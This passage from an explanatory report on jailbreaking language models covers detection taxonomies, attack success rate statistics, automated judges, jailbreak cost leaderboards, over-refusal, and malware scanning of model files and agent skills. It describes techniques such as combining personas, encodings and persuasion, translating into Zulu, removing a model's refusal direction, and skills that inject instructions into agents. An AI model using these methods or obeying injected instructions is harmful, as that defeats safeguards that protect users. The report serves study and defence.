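Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the taxonomy could help GPT-5 recognise attacks. They selected 91 successful jailbreaks, excluding the three system-prompt tasks because malicious intent was hard to judge there. GPT-5 read only the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It detected 60 of the attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it, gaining 13 detections and losing two. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

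However, all 91 conversations were attacks. A list of tricks may have made GPT-5 better at recognising jailbreaks, or simply more likely to flag any conversation, and a test without harmless conversations can't distinguish the two. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false positives the less serious error, but false positives could make the detector unusable in a product whose users are mostly honest.

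GPT-5 was much worse at identifying the techniques, and the taxonomy helped it less with this than with noticing that something was wrong. In a second test, it read the conversation up to the model's final reply and listed the techniques that were likely to work. On average, it named 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the second-level techniques, the share rose from 14% to 20%.

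### Three taxonomies compared

The other two taxonomies sort attacks by different principles. Hong and colleagues start with the attacker's access to the model, then divide attacks by tactic into small "atomic" units that can be combined. They classify defences and model weaknesses separately. Peláez-González and colleagues sort attacks by the gap in training they exploit. They keep mismatched generalisation and competing objectives as categories and add two more, one for lack of robustness, where small changes such as typos alter the model's behaviour, and one for mixed attacks.

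Suppose a bakery's chatbot has instructions not to reveal the secret spice in its ginger biscuits. A user writes in Welsh, says that a doctor told them to find out, and asks a series of questions that each rule out a few spices. The three taxonomies would class the parts of this attack roughly as follows:

| Part of the attack | Giarrusso's families | Hong's tactics | Peláez-González's training gaps |
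|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in Welsh | Encoding and obfuscation | Obfuscation and encoding | Mismatched generalisation |
| Citing a doctor | Persuasion | Intent concealment, as the closest fit | Competing objectives |
| Narrowing the options | Data poisoning | Multi-turn contextual attack | No specific category |

In the last scheme, the whole conversation would be a mixed attack.

The taxonomy from the Rome challenge is the most useful for a defender who monitors conversations. Its labels mostly describe what a reviewer can see in the text, it gives persuasion a family of its own, and some evidence suggests it improves detection. The training-gap taxonomy is more useful to the model's developer, who needs to add safety examples in more languages if the Welsh caused the failure, or work on the balance between helpfulness and safety if the doctor's advice did. But the cause is hard to see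 from a transcript. The model might have given in to the doctor's advice because its safety training contained few persuasive requests, which would be mismatched generalisation again. The scheme by Hong and colleagues suits researchers who compare attacks, because it records what access each one requires.

None of the three would tell the bakery whether the user really has an allergy.

### Why attackers combine techniques

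One technique rarely defeats every safeguard in a deployed system. Disguise may get a request past an input filter without making the model willing to answer, so an attacker might add a persona or a persuasive reason. Some techniques also make up for the drawbacks of others. For example, scrambled text is hard for the model to read, so some attacks add worked examples to help, as described by Peláez-González and colleagues. They consider attacks that combine techniques the most persistent threat, because a defence against one weakness leaves the others open.

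The Rome challenge doesn't show that combining more families generally helps. Excluding plain requests, the conversations in the table above averaged 1.9 labels each, and the successful ones averaged 1.8. Some combinations may still work well. Prefix injection combined with a mix of legitimate and harmful goals succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, though escalation alone did about as well.

Combining techniques also makes each family's success rate hard to interpret. If a conversation includes role-play, persuasion and an override, its success counts towards all three, even if only one mattered. Studying every combination separately isn't practical, because seven families can form 127 combinations and the challenge produced only 185 successes. A catch-all category for mixed attacks avoids double counting but hides which techniques were involved. Overlapping labels, which Giarrusso's and Hong's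 groups both use, describe the attacks better. To find out how much one technique contributes, researchers need to test the same request with and without it, as Wei and colleagues did with paired prompts.

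## How jailbreak success is measured

Researchers usually report the result of a jailbreak test as an attack success rate (ASR). If n of m attacks succeed, then

ASR = n / m.

The same jailbreak on the same model can have very different success rates, depending on what the researchers ask for, how many tries they allow and how they decide whether an attack worked. A rate of 30% may mean that 30% of attempts succeeded, or that 30% of requests got an answer at least once in 50 attempts.

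### Repeated tries

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 2% chance of success per attempt becomes a 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64% chance of at least one success over 50 attempts. Resending a message takes a chatbot user almost no effort, and someone who wants one set of instructions needs only one success, so the 50-attempt figure is often closer to the real risk.

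A model refuses some requests much more firmly than others, so real attempts are not fully independent. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of 15 models with downloadable weights, published in December 2026 by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on every model, in a sandbox without network access. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests. The most compliant model, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and at least once with 68.3% of the requests.

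Five independent attempts would have raised MiniMax's success rate from 44.2% to 1 − 0.558^5 ≈ 95%. If the model had always complied with the same 44.2% of requests and never with the rest, the extra attempts would have added nothing. The measured rate lies between 44.2% and 95%. When the single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard requests, the formula gives only an upper limit.

A test with no successes also leaves some uncertainty. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

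p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 failed attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 50 independent attempts would succeed 78% of the time.

The number of tries can also distort comparisons between attacks. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 17 attacks and gave most automated methods up to 50 revisions of the prompt for each question. Fixed prompts copied from the internet were used without revision. For an attack that only changes the model's sampling settings, they generated 50 replies per question and counted a success if any of them worked. These are reasonable ways to run each attack, but part of the difference in success rates comes from how many tries each attack got.

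### Which requests to test

A test with many mild requests will produce a high success rate even if the jailbreak does nothing. Chu and colleagues wrote or collected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories that companies' usage policies prohibit. Meta's Llama 3 answered 39% of them without any jailbreak. Under the formal definition, these answers don't count as jailbreaks. With AIM, a well-known role-play prompt, Llama 3's rate fell to zero, probably because the model had learned to reject such prompts. A success rate therefore needs a baseline, the rate for the same requests without the attack.

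Success rates also depend on the subject of the request. In Arena's test, the models complied with 18.9% of requests for help with scams and 11.6% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

Some requests are harmful only because the user states a bad purpose. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. If a jailbreak removes the purpose, the remaining question about getting a gun has legitimate answers, and it is unclear whether the attack has achieved anything. The researchers, from the non-profit FAR.AI, therefore wrote 180 technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and had two specialists rate each one. They added 180 simpler requests with an openly harmful aim. The specialists agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial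 and educational ones.

FAR.AI also measured a baseline by sending each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak and counting a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. So when a jailbreak later worked on most of the requests in a subject, the jailbreak was clearly responsible.

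### Who decides that an attack worked

Tests with thousands of replies need an automatic judge. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the judges used in seven well-known studies of jailbreak attacks. The judges differ in method and criterion. Some check whether the model refused, while others check whether the reply answers the question, is harmful or breaks a company's policy.

The simplest judge searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. It misses jailbreaks where the model apologises but still gives the instructions, and it wrongly counts replies that contain none of the phrases but say nothing useful.

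Other judges are language models that give a yes-or-no verdict. Shen and colleagues used one in their study of forum prompts to decide whether each reply answered the question. HarmBench, a benchmark from 2024, includes a version of Llama-2-13B trained for this task. This kind of judge can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar words, but its verdict doesn't distinguish a vague answer from a detailed one.

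StrongREJECT, also from 2024, instead has a judge use a rubric to score whether the model refused, how specific the answer is and how convincing it is. A general remark that chemicals can be dangerous is not a refusal, but it would score low on specificity. According to Huang and colleagues, the scores can still be distorted by what they call jailbreak noise, the irrelevant material that an attack adds to the reply. If the attacker asked for a story, for example, the reply may contain several paragraphs of plot and only two sentences of instructions, or no instructions at all.

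### JailMeter

Huang and colleagues published JailMeter in July 2026 to remove this noise before judging. It uses several language-model agents in sequence:

1. One agent divides the reply into short units, such as a warning or a step in a procedure.
2. Another selects the units that help to answer the original harmful question.
3. Two more score the selection, from 0 to 1, for relevance (r) and conciseness (c), and give reasons.
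4. The selecting agent revises its choice in response, and the cycle repeats while the quality score improves, up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. A final agent sees only the original question and the selected evidence, and decides whether the attack succeeded.

The quality score is

Q = r − β(1 − c),

where β sets the penalty for irrelevant text. The selected evidence also gives a human reviewer something short to check.

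To test JailMeter, the researchers wrote 60 harmful questions and applied 11 kinds of jailbreak to each, which gave 660 prompts for GPT-4o mini. They discarded replies that contained refusal phrases, since most judges handle those easily, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. A reply counted as a success if the model had understood the question and answered it completely, clearly and on topic. JailMeter matched 321 of the 330 labels (97.27%), substantially more than the existing judges the researchers tested. They also used its decisions to train a single 7-billion-parameter model that performs the whole evaluation in one pass with similar reliability.

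The agreement is impressive for a set of difficult cases, but all the replies came from one fairly old model, and the researchers set both the labelling rule and the judge's criterion. They also discarded every reply with an apology, which removed cases where a model apologises and then complies. An answer can also be complete, clear and relevant but still wrong.

### How judges' errors affect the rate

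FAR.AI's judge is stricter about content. GPT-5.4-mini gives each reply three scores from 0 to 1, for compliance, for relevance and for the share of expected harmful details that it contains. A success needs at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the last. Timm and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 replies and found 89.0% agreement. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. (The reviewers had rechecked only the 84 replies on which the judge and the human label disagreed. This could raise the agreement but not lower it, and before the recheck it was 86%.)

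If a is the share of failures that a judge counts as successes and b is the share of successes that it misses, a true success rate p appears as

measured rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p).

With FAR.AI's error rates, a true jailbreak success rate of 1% would appear as 3%, and a true rate of 50% as 39%. The judge therefore makes very robust models look weaker than they are and weak models look more robust. When attacks rarely succeed, even a few false successes can outnumber the real ones.

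Jailbreak success is also harder to measure when a model controls tools, because the harm may come from an action rather than the reply. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model took an action before eventually refusing. A judge that read only the last message would have recorded these cases as refusals.

### Compliant but useless answers

A jailbroken model may cooperate fully and still give a wrong answer. Researchers call this an empty jailbreak. Few judges can detect one, because checking a weapons procedure, for example, requires an expert and sometimes a laboratory.

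Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of the model's usefulness that the jailbreak destroys. If A is its accuracy without the added refusals and A_J is its accuracy when jailbroken, then

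tax = (A − A_J) / A.

The tax reached 91% for some attacks and was close to zero for others. Only many-shot attacks and a simple change to the system prompt consistently preserved the models' ability. An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax. If a model normally gets 95% of answers right, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time with an 80% tax would produce correct answers to about 17% of requests, while an attack that succeeds 40% of the time with no tax would produce correct answers to 38%.

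Nikolić and colleagues also found no sign that more capable models lost less ability when jailbroken, but this may no longer be true. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues, whose tests included multiple-choice questions, concluded that jailbroken frontier models keep their abilities. Timm and colleagues cite them as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable. The earlier experiments used models from 2025 or before, so the newer result is the better guide to current systems, and developers can't count on a jailbreak to make a model's answers worse.

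Neither study establishes how useful the answers would be to a criminal. Huang and colleagues object that questions in subjects with easily checked answers may not resemble real malicious requests. A model that picks the right option in a biology test might still leave out a step when writing a long procedure.

### Successful attacks that are easy to stop

*JailbreakRadar*, which appeared at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, is one of the broadest comparisons of attacks. Chu and colleagues ran the 17 attacks on nine models, with the same 160 questions and the same judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the success rates were:

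| Attack | Llama 3 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Average of all models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (role-play prompt from the internet) | 0% | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Translation into Zulu | 14% | 76% | 49% | 30% |
| DrAttack (harmless-looking synonyms) | 35% | 79% | 74% | 63% |
| LAA (random search from a written prompt) | 88% | 74% | 100% | 87% |

The Zulu results fit the pattern Wei and colleagues found with encoded requests. The Zulu attack worked on 76% of questions with GPT-4 and 79% with GPT-3.5, but on only 18% with Vicuna, a smaller model. Vicuna answered 99% of the same questions under the AIM attack. It probably could not process Zulu well enough for the Zulu attack to work.

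LAA had the highest average, but that does not necessarily make it the most dangerous method. The researchers also tested the attacks against eight defences, and one of them, the classifier PromptGuard, cut LAA's success rate to zero. LAA varies a human-written prompt, so its prompts closely resemble one another, and a detector that flags one is likely to flag the rest. Other attacks that start from existing prompts had the same weakness.

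PAIR and TAP were less successful before defences were added. PAIR, for example, worked on 46% of questions with Llama 3. Both methods use a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure, which produces varied and natural prompts. They still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences in place. A high success rate against a model without filters is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a product that has them, although an attacker who knows about a filter can change the attack to avoid it.

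All nine models are now old, and the percentages are out of date. The difference between repetitive and varied attacks should hold longer, because it depends on how detectors learn.

### The gap between normal and attacked scores

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much safety a system loses under attack. It calls this the resilience gap:

gap = safety score in normal use − safety score under attack.

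For text systems, the MLCommons benchmark sets a baseline with 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories, written as an ordinary user might write them. The testers then apply publicly known jailbreaks and grade the replies by the same rubric, both overall and for each type of hazard. A separate part of the benchmark combines text with images. All 39 models that MLCommons tested scored worse under attack than in normal use.

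Using one rubric for both conditions prevents the common error of mistaking a change of judge for a change in safety. But the gap can mislead a buyer who looks at it alone. A model whose score falls from 60 to 55 has a smaller gap than one whose score falls from 95 to 85, although the first model is much less safe in both conditions. The attacks are also public, so a developer could reduce the gap by training against those particular prompts. In June 2026, MLCommons listed the benchmark as version 0.5, a draft release.

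Conley and Chang recommend a similar comparison between single prompts and longer conversations. They suggest that companies publish success rates for each attack strategy with every new model, and manually review any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. In their tests, the rate rose by 22 points for GPT-5.4 and 9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, so only GPT-5.4 would need a review.

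### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The success rate of one jailbreak doesn't show how hard it is to find an effective one. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues divided the dangerous requests into chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber domains, with 72 requests in each. They counted a technique as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in a domain.

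The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from publications, code repositories and forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others add something to these, such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker had chosen.

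Running all 1,500 combinations on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested them in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half, and tested those on the full 72. The first stage should eliminate few good techniques, since one that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing.

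| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The success rates of the two searches across domains and models had a rank correlation of 0.93, so expertise mostly led to more successes in domains that were already weak. Two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so in every other domain.

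The judge's errors may have made these counts too low. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes evenly across all techniques, a technique would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured 75%. So many combinations passed that the errors can't have been quite that even, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed some jailbreaks.

### What the costs mean

The averages above are simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also estimated what an attacker who wanted just one would pay:

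cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

The imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and gives the survivors a longer test of 103 attempts in all. The number comes from a standard formula for distinguishing a true success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting a technique that is only at the threshold and an 80% chance of recognising one at 85%:

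[ (1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 103.

If one combination in ten passes the short test, the attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average. The estimated effort is also higher when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because they reveal fewer separate weaknesses.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
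|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 lower bound comes from applying the rule of three to a search that found nothing. Every such search gets the same bound, so it mostly reflects how much FAR.AI searched and can't show whether Claude or GPT is stronger. The other figures depend on the settings. When the researchers varied how the attacker screens combinations, Grok's median cost ranged from $120 to $925 and Gemini's from $285 to $3,300, but the order of the models never changed.

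According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost as little as $24 in the cyber domain. The announcement also says that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the full paper records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement notes that these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

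The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded them because of their cost, while noting that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. A result of zero means a model resisted a large set of fixed attacks.

Another measure of the effort a jailbreak takes is how long an expert needs to develop it, which includes the attacker's ability to adapt. Davies reported in December 2025 that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to develop, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Over six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, which Davies attributes to investment in safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since scores on ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

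FAR.AI's published results cover models up to July 2026. For newer ones, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from a mixture of single-turn and multi-turn attacks:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses its own attacks and requests, so these rates can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's counts. A model could yield no universal jailbreak and still fail on 1.4% of attempts, if the successful attacks used different techniques. Over 50 attempts, a 1.4% success rate per attempt could give an attacker as much as a 51% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 5.7% rate as much as a 95% chance. The actual figures would probably be lower, as they were in Arena's test.

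### Refusing harmless requests

Making a filter stricter usually blocks more attacks and more harmless requests. At the extreme, a program that refused every message would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. A low success rate may therefore reflect a better safeguard or just a stricter setting, and only a test with harmless requests can distinguish them.

The harmless requests need to resemble the harmful ones. Almost any model will help with a cake recipe, but it may refuse a question about storing pesticides safely because the question shares much of its vocabulary with a request to misuse them. Researchers call this over-refusal. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced an index that tests for both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests, using requests about the same types of harm. It combines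 four public tests, including the over-refusal test OR-Bench, with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as political bias, where people disagree about the right answer.

The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals. The type of average matters in any such score. For example, a model that refused everything would score 60% on an ordinary average that gives refusals 60% of the weight, but zero on a geometric mean, which raises each share to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A buyer is safer looking at both shares, since a hospital and a children's game might reasonably want different balances.

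The loss of helpfulness can be large compared with the gain in security, as Guo and colleagues found when they left the penalty for needless refusals out of their hierarchy training.

When FAR.AI sent harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without a jailbreak, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all of them before the model wrote anything. OpenAI's safeguards did the same for at least 80% of the biological and cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but for fewer than 20% in the other domains, where most refusals came from the model itself. With jailbreaks added, both systems resisted all 1,500 combinations. But every request in the test was harmful, so the results don't show how many ordinary questions from chemists or security engineers each system would also have blocked.

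## Why malware scanners do not detect jailbreaks

A malware scanner checks whether a file contains a harmful program. It may compare the file with known malware, look for suspicious features, or run the file in isolation and monitor what it does. A jailbreak is usually a message that a user types into a chat window, so the scanner may never receive it. Even if it did, it would find little evidence of harm, because the harm depends on how the model interprets the text.

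### How a scanner decides

A scanner's quickest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The scanner looks up the hash in a database of known malware, and a match almost certainly means that the file is an exact copy. Changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different hash. A company could hash every message to its chatbot, but this would only catch exact copies of known jailbreaks.

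Scanning services often leave text out. VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines, now has a plug-in that connects it to AI agents. According to VirusTotal (2026), the plug-in automatically uploads program files for analysis but never scripts, markdown or plain text. Its strictest setting blocks only files whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged. People's text files may be private, which is a good reason not to upload them, but a jailbreak prompt saved in one would go unchecked.

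Scanners also search for byte patterns, which are sequences that appear in known malware. *Vibe Coded Malware* explains that attackers often build malware with shared tools, which leave recurring patterns in the code. A pattern from one sample can therefore catch others in the same family. This method needs a sequence that stays the same across attacks and is rare in harmless files. A jailbreak in plain English may contain no such sequence, because the attacker can reword all of it and the individual words are common.

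YARA is a widely used language for writing more flexible patterns. A YARA rule consists of a set of strings and a logical expression that combines them, according to a copy of its documentation on Trendshift. For example, a rule might require one string and either of two others. The strings can be ordinary text, so an engineer could run YARA on prompts, but it is difficult to choose the strings.

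Heuristics look for features that are common in malware, and can flag a file that nobody has seen before. One such feature is entropy, which measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy on a scale from 0 to 1 is

H = −(1/8) Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Compressed or encrypted data has a byte entropy close to 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and malware authors often compress or encrypt their code to hide it. English prose scores a little over 0.5, because it uses few of the possible byte values and uses some letters far more than others. Even a message in Base64, an encoding that represents data with 64 ordinary characters, can't score much above log₂(64)/8 = 0.75. A jailbreak's entropy therefore doesn't stand out.

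Finally, the scanner can run the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the file can do no damage. The sandbox records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start other programs or contact a server. This can expose malware that looks harmless on disk but starts encrypting documents when it runs. But a prompt is not a program, so the sandbox has nothing to run. The model's server receives the prompt as text, does calculations and sends text back, so it makes much the same system calls whether the answer is a recipe or instructions for a weapon.

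If the model controls tools, however, a jailbroken agent might delete files or copy a database, and software that monitors behaviour could notice. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injections have developed into a new class of malware whose attacks pass through seven stages. In this account, the injected prompt only gives the attacker initial access, so a behavioural monitor would have its best chance of detecting the attack at later stages. The monitor may still miss actions that resemble the agent's normal work, like many of the small tasks in the 2025 espionage campaign.

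Scanners work well when there is a program to examine. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) describes a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. It had a valid digital signature, so the first checks did not flag it. Behavioural analysis then found that the signer was unusual for those organisations and that the file's entropy was 0.999970. A sandbox confirmed that it was malware, and the security software blocked it.

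The application was one of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, such as code that a language model had helped to write. Only 12 of them were found on customers' computers, and all 12 set off alerts. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells the products that raised these alerts. Its researchers also searched for samples they already knew about, so the study can't show how much AI-written malware goes unnoticed. Still, their explanation, that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs, is reasonable. If someone jailbreaks a model to write ransomware, a scanner may well catch the ransomware later, but it won't detect the jailbreak.

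### A harmless sentence and its rewordings

Suppose a company wants to block the message "Hello, could you suggest a simple soup to make on a cold evening?" The sender can replace six parts of it without changing the meaning much:

| Part | Eight alternatives |
|---|---|
| Greeting | hello, hi, hey, hello there, hi there, hey there, good day, greetings |
| Request | could you, can you, would you, will you, could you please, can you please, would you please, will you please |
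| Verb | suggest, recommend, propose, name, pick, choose, find, think of |
| Difficulty | a simple, an easy, a basic, a straightforward, an uncomplicated, an undemanding, a no-fuss, a fuss-free |
| Cooking | make, cook, prepare, fix, whip up, put together, throw together, rustle up |
| Weather | cold, chilly, cool, wintry, freezing, frosty, icy, nippy |

Since the sender can combine these choices freely, there are

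8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 8⁶ = 262,144

versions of the sentence. A hash or a rule for the exact wording catches one of them.

A better rule would list all 48 alternatives and match any combination of them. This rule is easy to write and would catch all 262,144 versions with few false positives, but it works only if the defender thinks of the same words as the sender. If the sender adds two more alternatives for each part, there are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 versions, and the rule catches about 26% of them. If the sender moves "on a cold evening" to the start of the sentence, the rule catches none.

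The defender could instead flag any message that contains words all the versions share, such as "soup" and "evening", in any order. This rule catches every version in the table, but it also flags a question about whether soup left out since yesterday evening is safe to eat, and it misses a request for a warming broth on a snowy night. Adding more words for food and times of day would catch the broth request, but the rule would then flag a large share of all messages on a cooking website.

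Rules for detecting jailbreaks also match legitimate requests, since novelists ask models to play characters too. *SkillsMetric* (2026) had a similar problem when it used fixed rules to score 138,133 skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. The rules flagged only 1.75% of them, but the highest scores mostly went to legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and penetration-testing software, which have to mention passwords and run commands to work.

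Malware authors can also vary their code, and scanners have coped with this for decades. Each variant still has to work, and a sandbox can observe what it does however the code is written. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak would be to send it to the model and examine the reply, but deciding whether the reply is harmful requires a detector that judges meaning.

### Scanning model files

Malware scanners also check AI models, which makes their results easy to misread. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Since October 2025 it has also displayed results from VirusTotal (VirusTotal, 2025).

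A model's weights are only numbers, but some file formats store them alongside instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. The best-known is pickle, a format for the programming language Python. Software that loads a pickle file carries out its instructions, which can import functions and call them. Normally these calls rebuild the model, but an attacker can make the file call a function that runs commands on the victim's computer. The commands run when the victim loads the model, even if nobody prompts it.

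Newer formats such as Safetensors store data without such instructions, but pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

Ordinary antivirus software is little help with pickle files. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* acknowledges that ClamAV, the antivirus program Hugging Face uses, does not cover pickle attacks. Hugging Face therefore runs a second scan, which lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. When *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tried several scanners on a set of test models, ClamAV flagged none of them.

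But many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. A common image-recognition model, for instance, rebuilds itself with a general-purpose Python function that also appears in attacks. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious in any of them. They then compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models:

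| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner failed to read, which makes ModelScan especially look better than it is. Fickling permits only a short list of functions, so it flagged nearly everything. DITTO traces what a file would do with each function, without running the risky steps, and asks a language model whether that behavior looks like an attack. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

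Tools that watch a model file load can also miss malicious models. *PickleBall* (2025) tested one that loads each model and raises an alarm if it makes any of four system calls. The tool missed 40 of 84 malicious models because the four calls did not cover reading and writing files. ModelScan, which checks the file without loading it, missed nine.

All these tools look for harmful instructions in the file. Whether a model can be jailbroken depends on its weights. Write a model file as (c, w), where c is the loading code and w the weights. For a scanner S that examines only the code,

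S(c, w) = S(c, w′)

for any other set of weights w′. The first set might belong to a model that refuses harmful requests reliably, and the second to a model that refuses nothing. Both files get the same result.

Models that are safe to load but don't refuse harmful requests are easy to find. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used one to write attack samples for a test of security tools. It was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B without its refusal direction, the internal signal that Arditi and colleagues had identified. This kind of edit changes some of the model's weights and requires no extra loading code, so a scanner for malicious code has nothing to detect. Conversely, a model that refuses reliably could come in a file that attacks the computer. A clean scan is therefore a good reason to feel safer about loading a model, but it doesn't show whether the model will refuse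 harmful requests.

### Malicious skills for AI agents

An agent skill is a package that contains written instructions for an agent, in a file called SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent reads and follows the instructions when they seem relevant to a task. A malicious skill usually attacks the person who installed it, so its instructions are a prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. But scanners can examine a skill's files, so malicious skills show how well scanners handle harmful text when they do receive it.

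OpenClaw is an AI agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, including some that installed programs that steal data or control a computer remotely. Three days later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described skills that installed no program but changed what the agent would do the next time it started.

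The same month, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan everything on ClawHub. OpenClaw describes the process:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP file, always in the same way, so that identical skills produce identical hashes.
2. It computes the SHA-256 hash and looks it up in VirusTotal's database.
3. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of the file, ClawHub uploads it.
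4. Code Insight, a tool based on Google's Gemini model, reads the instructions and scripts and assesses what they do.
5. ClawHub approves skills that Code Insight considers benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones.

ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily. Only the second step relies on a signature, and the fourth uses a language model to judge meaning. OpenClaw still acknowledged that a skill with harmful instructions in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature", and that a carefully written prompt injection would not appear in a threat database.

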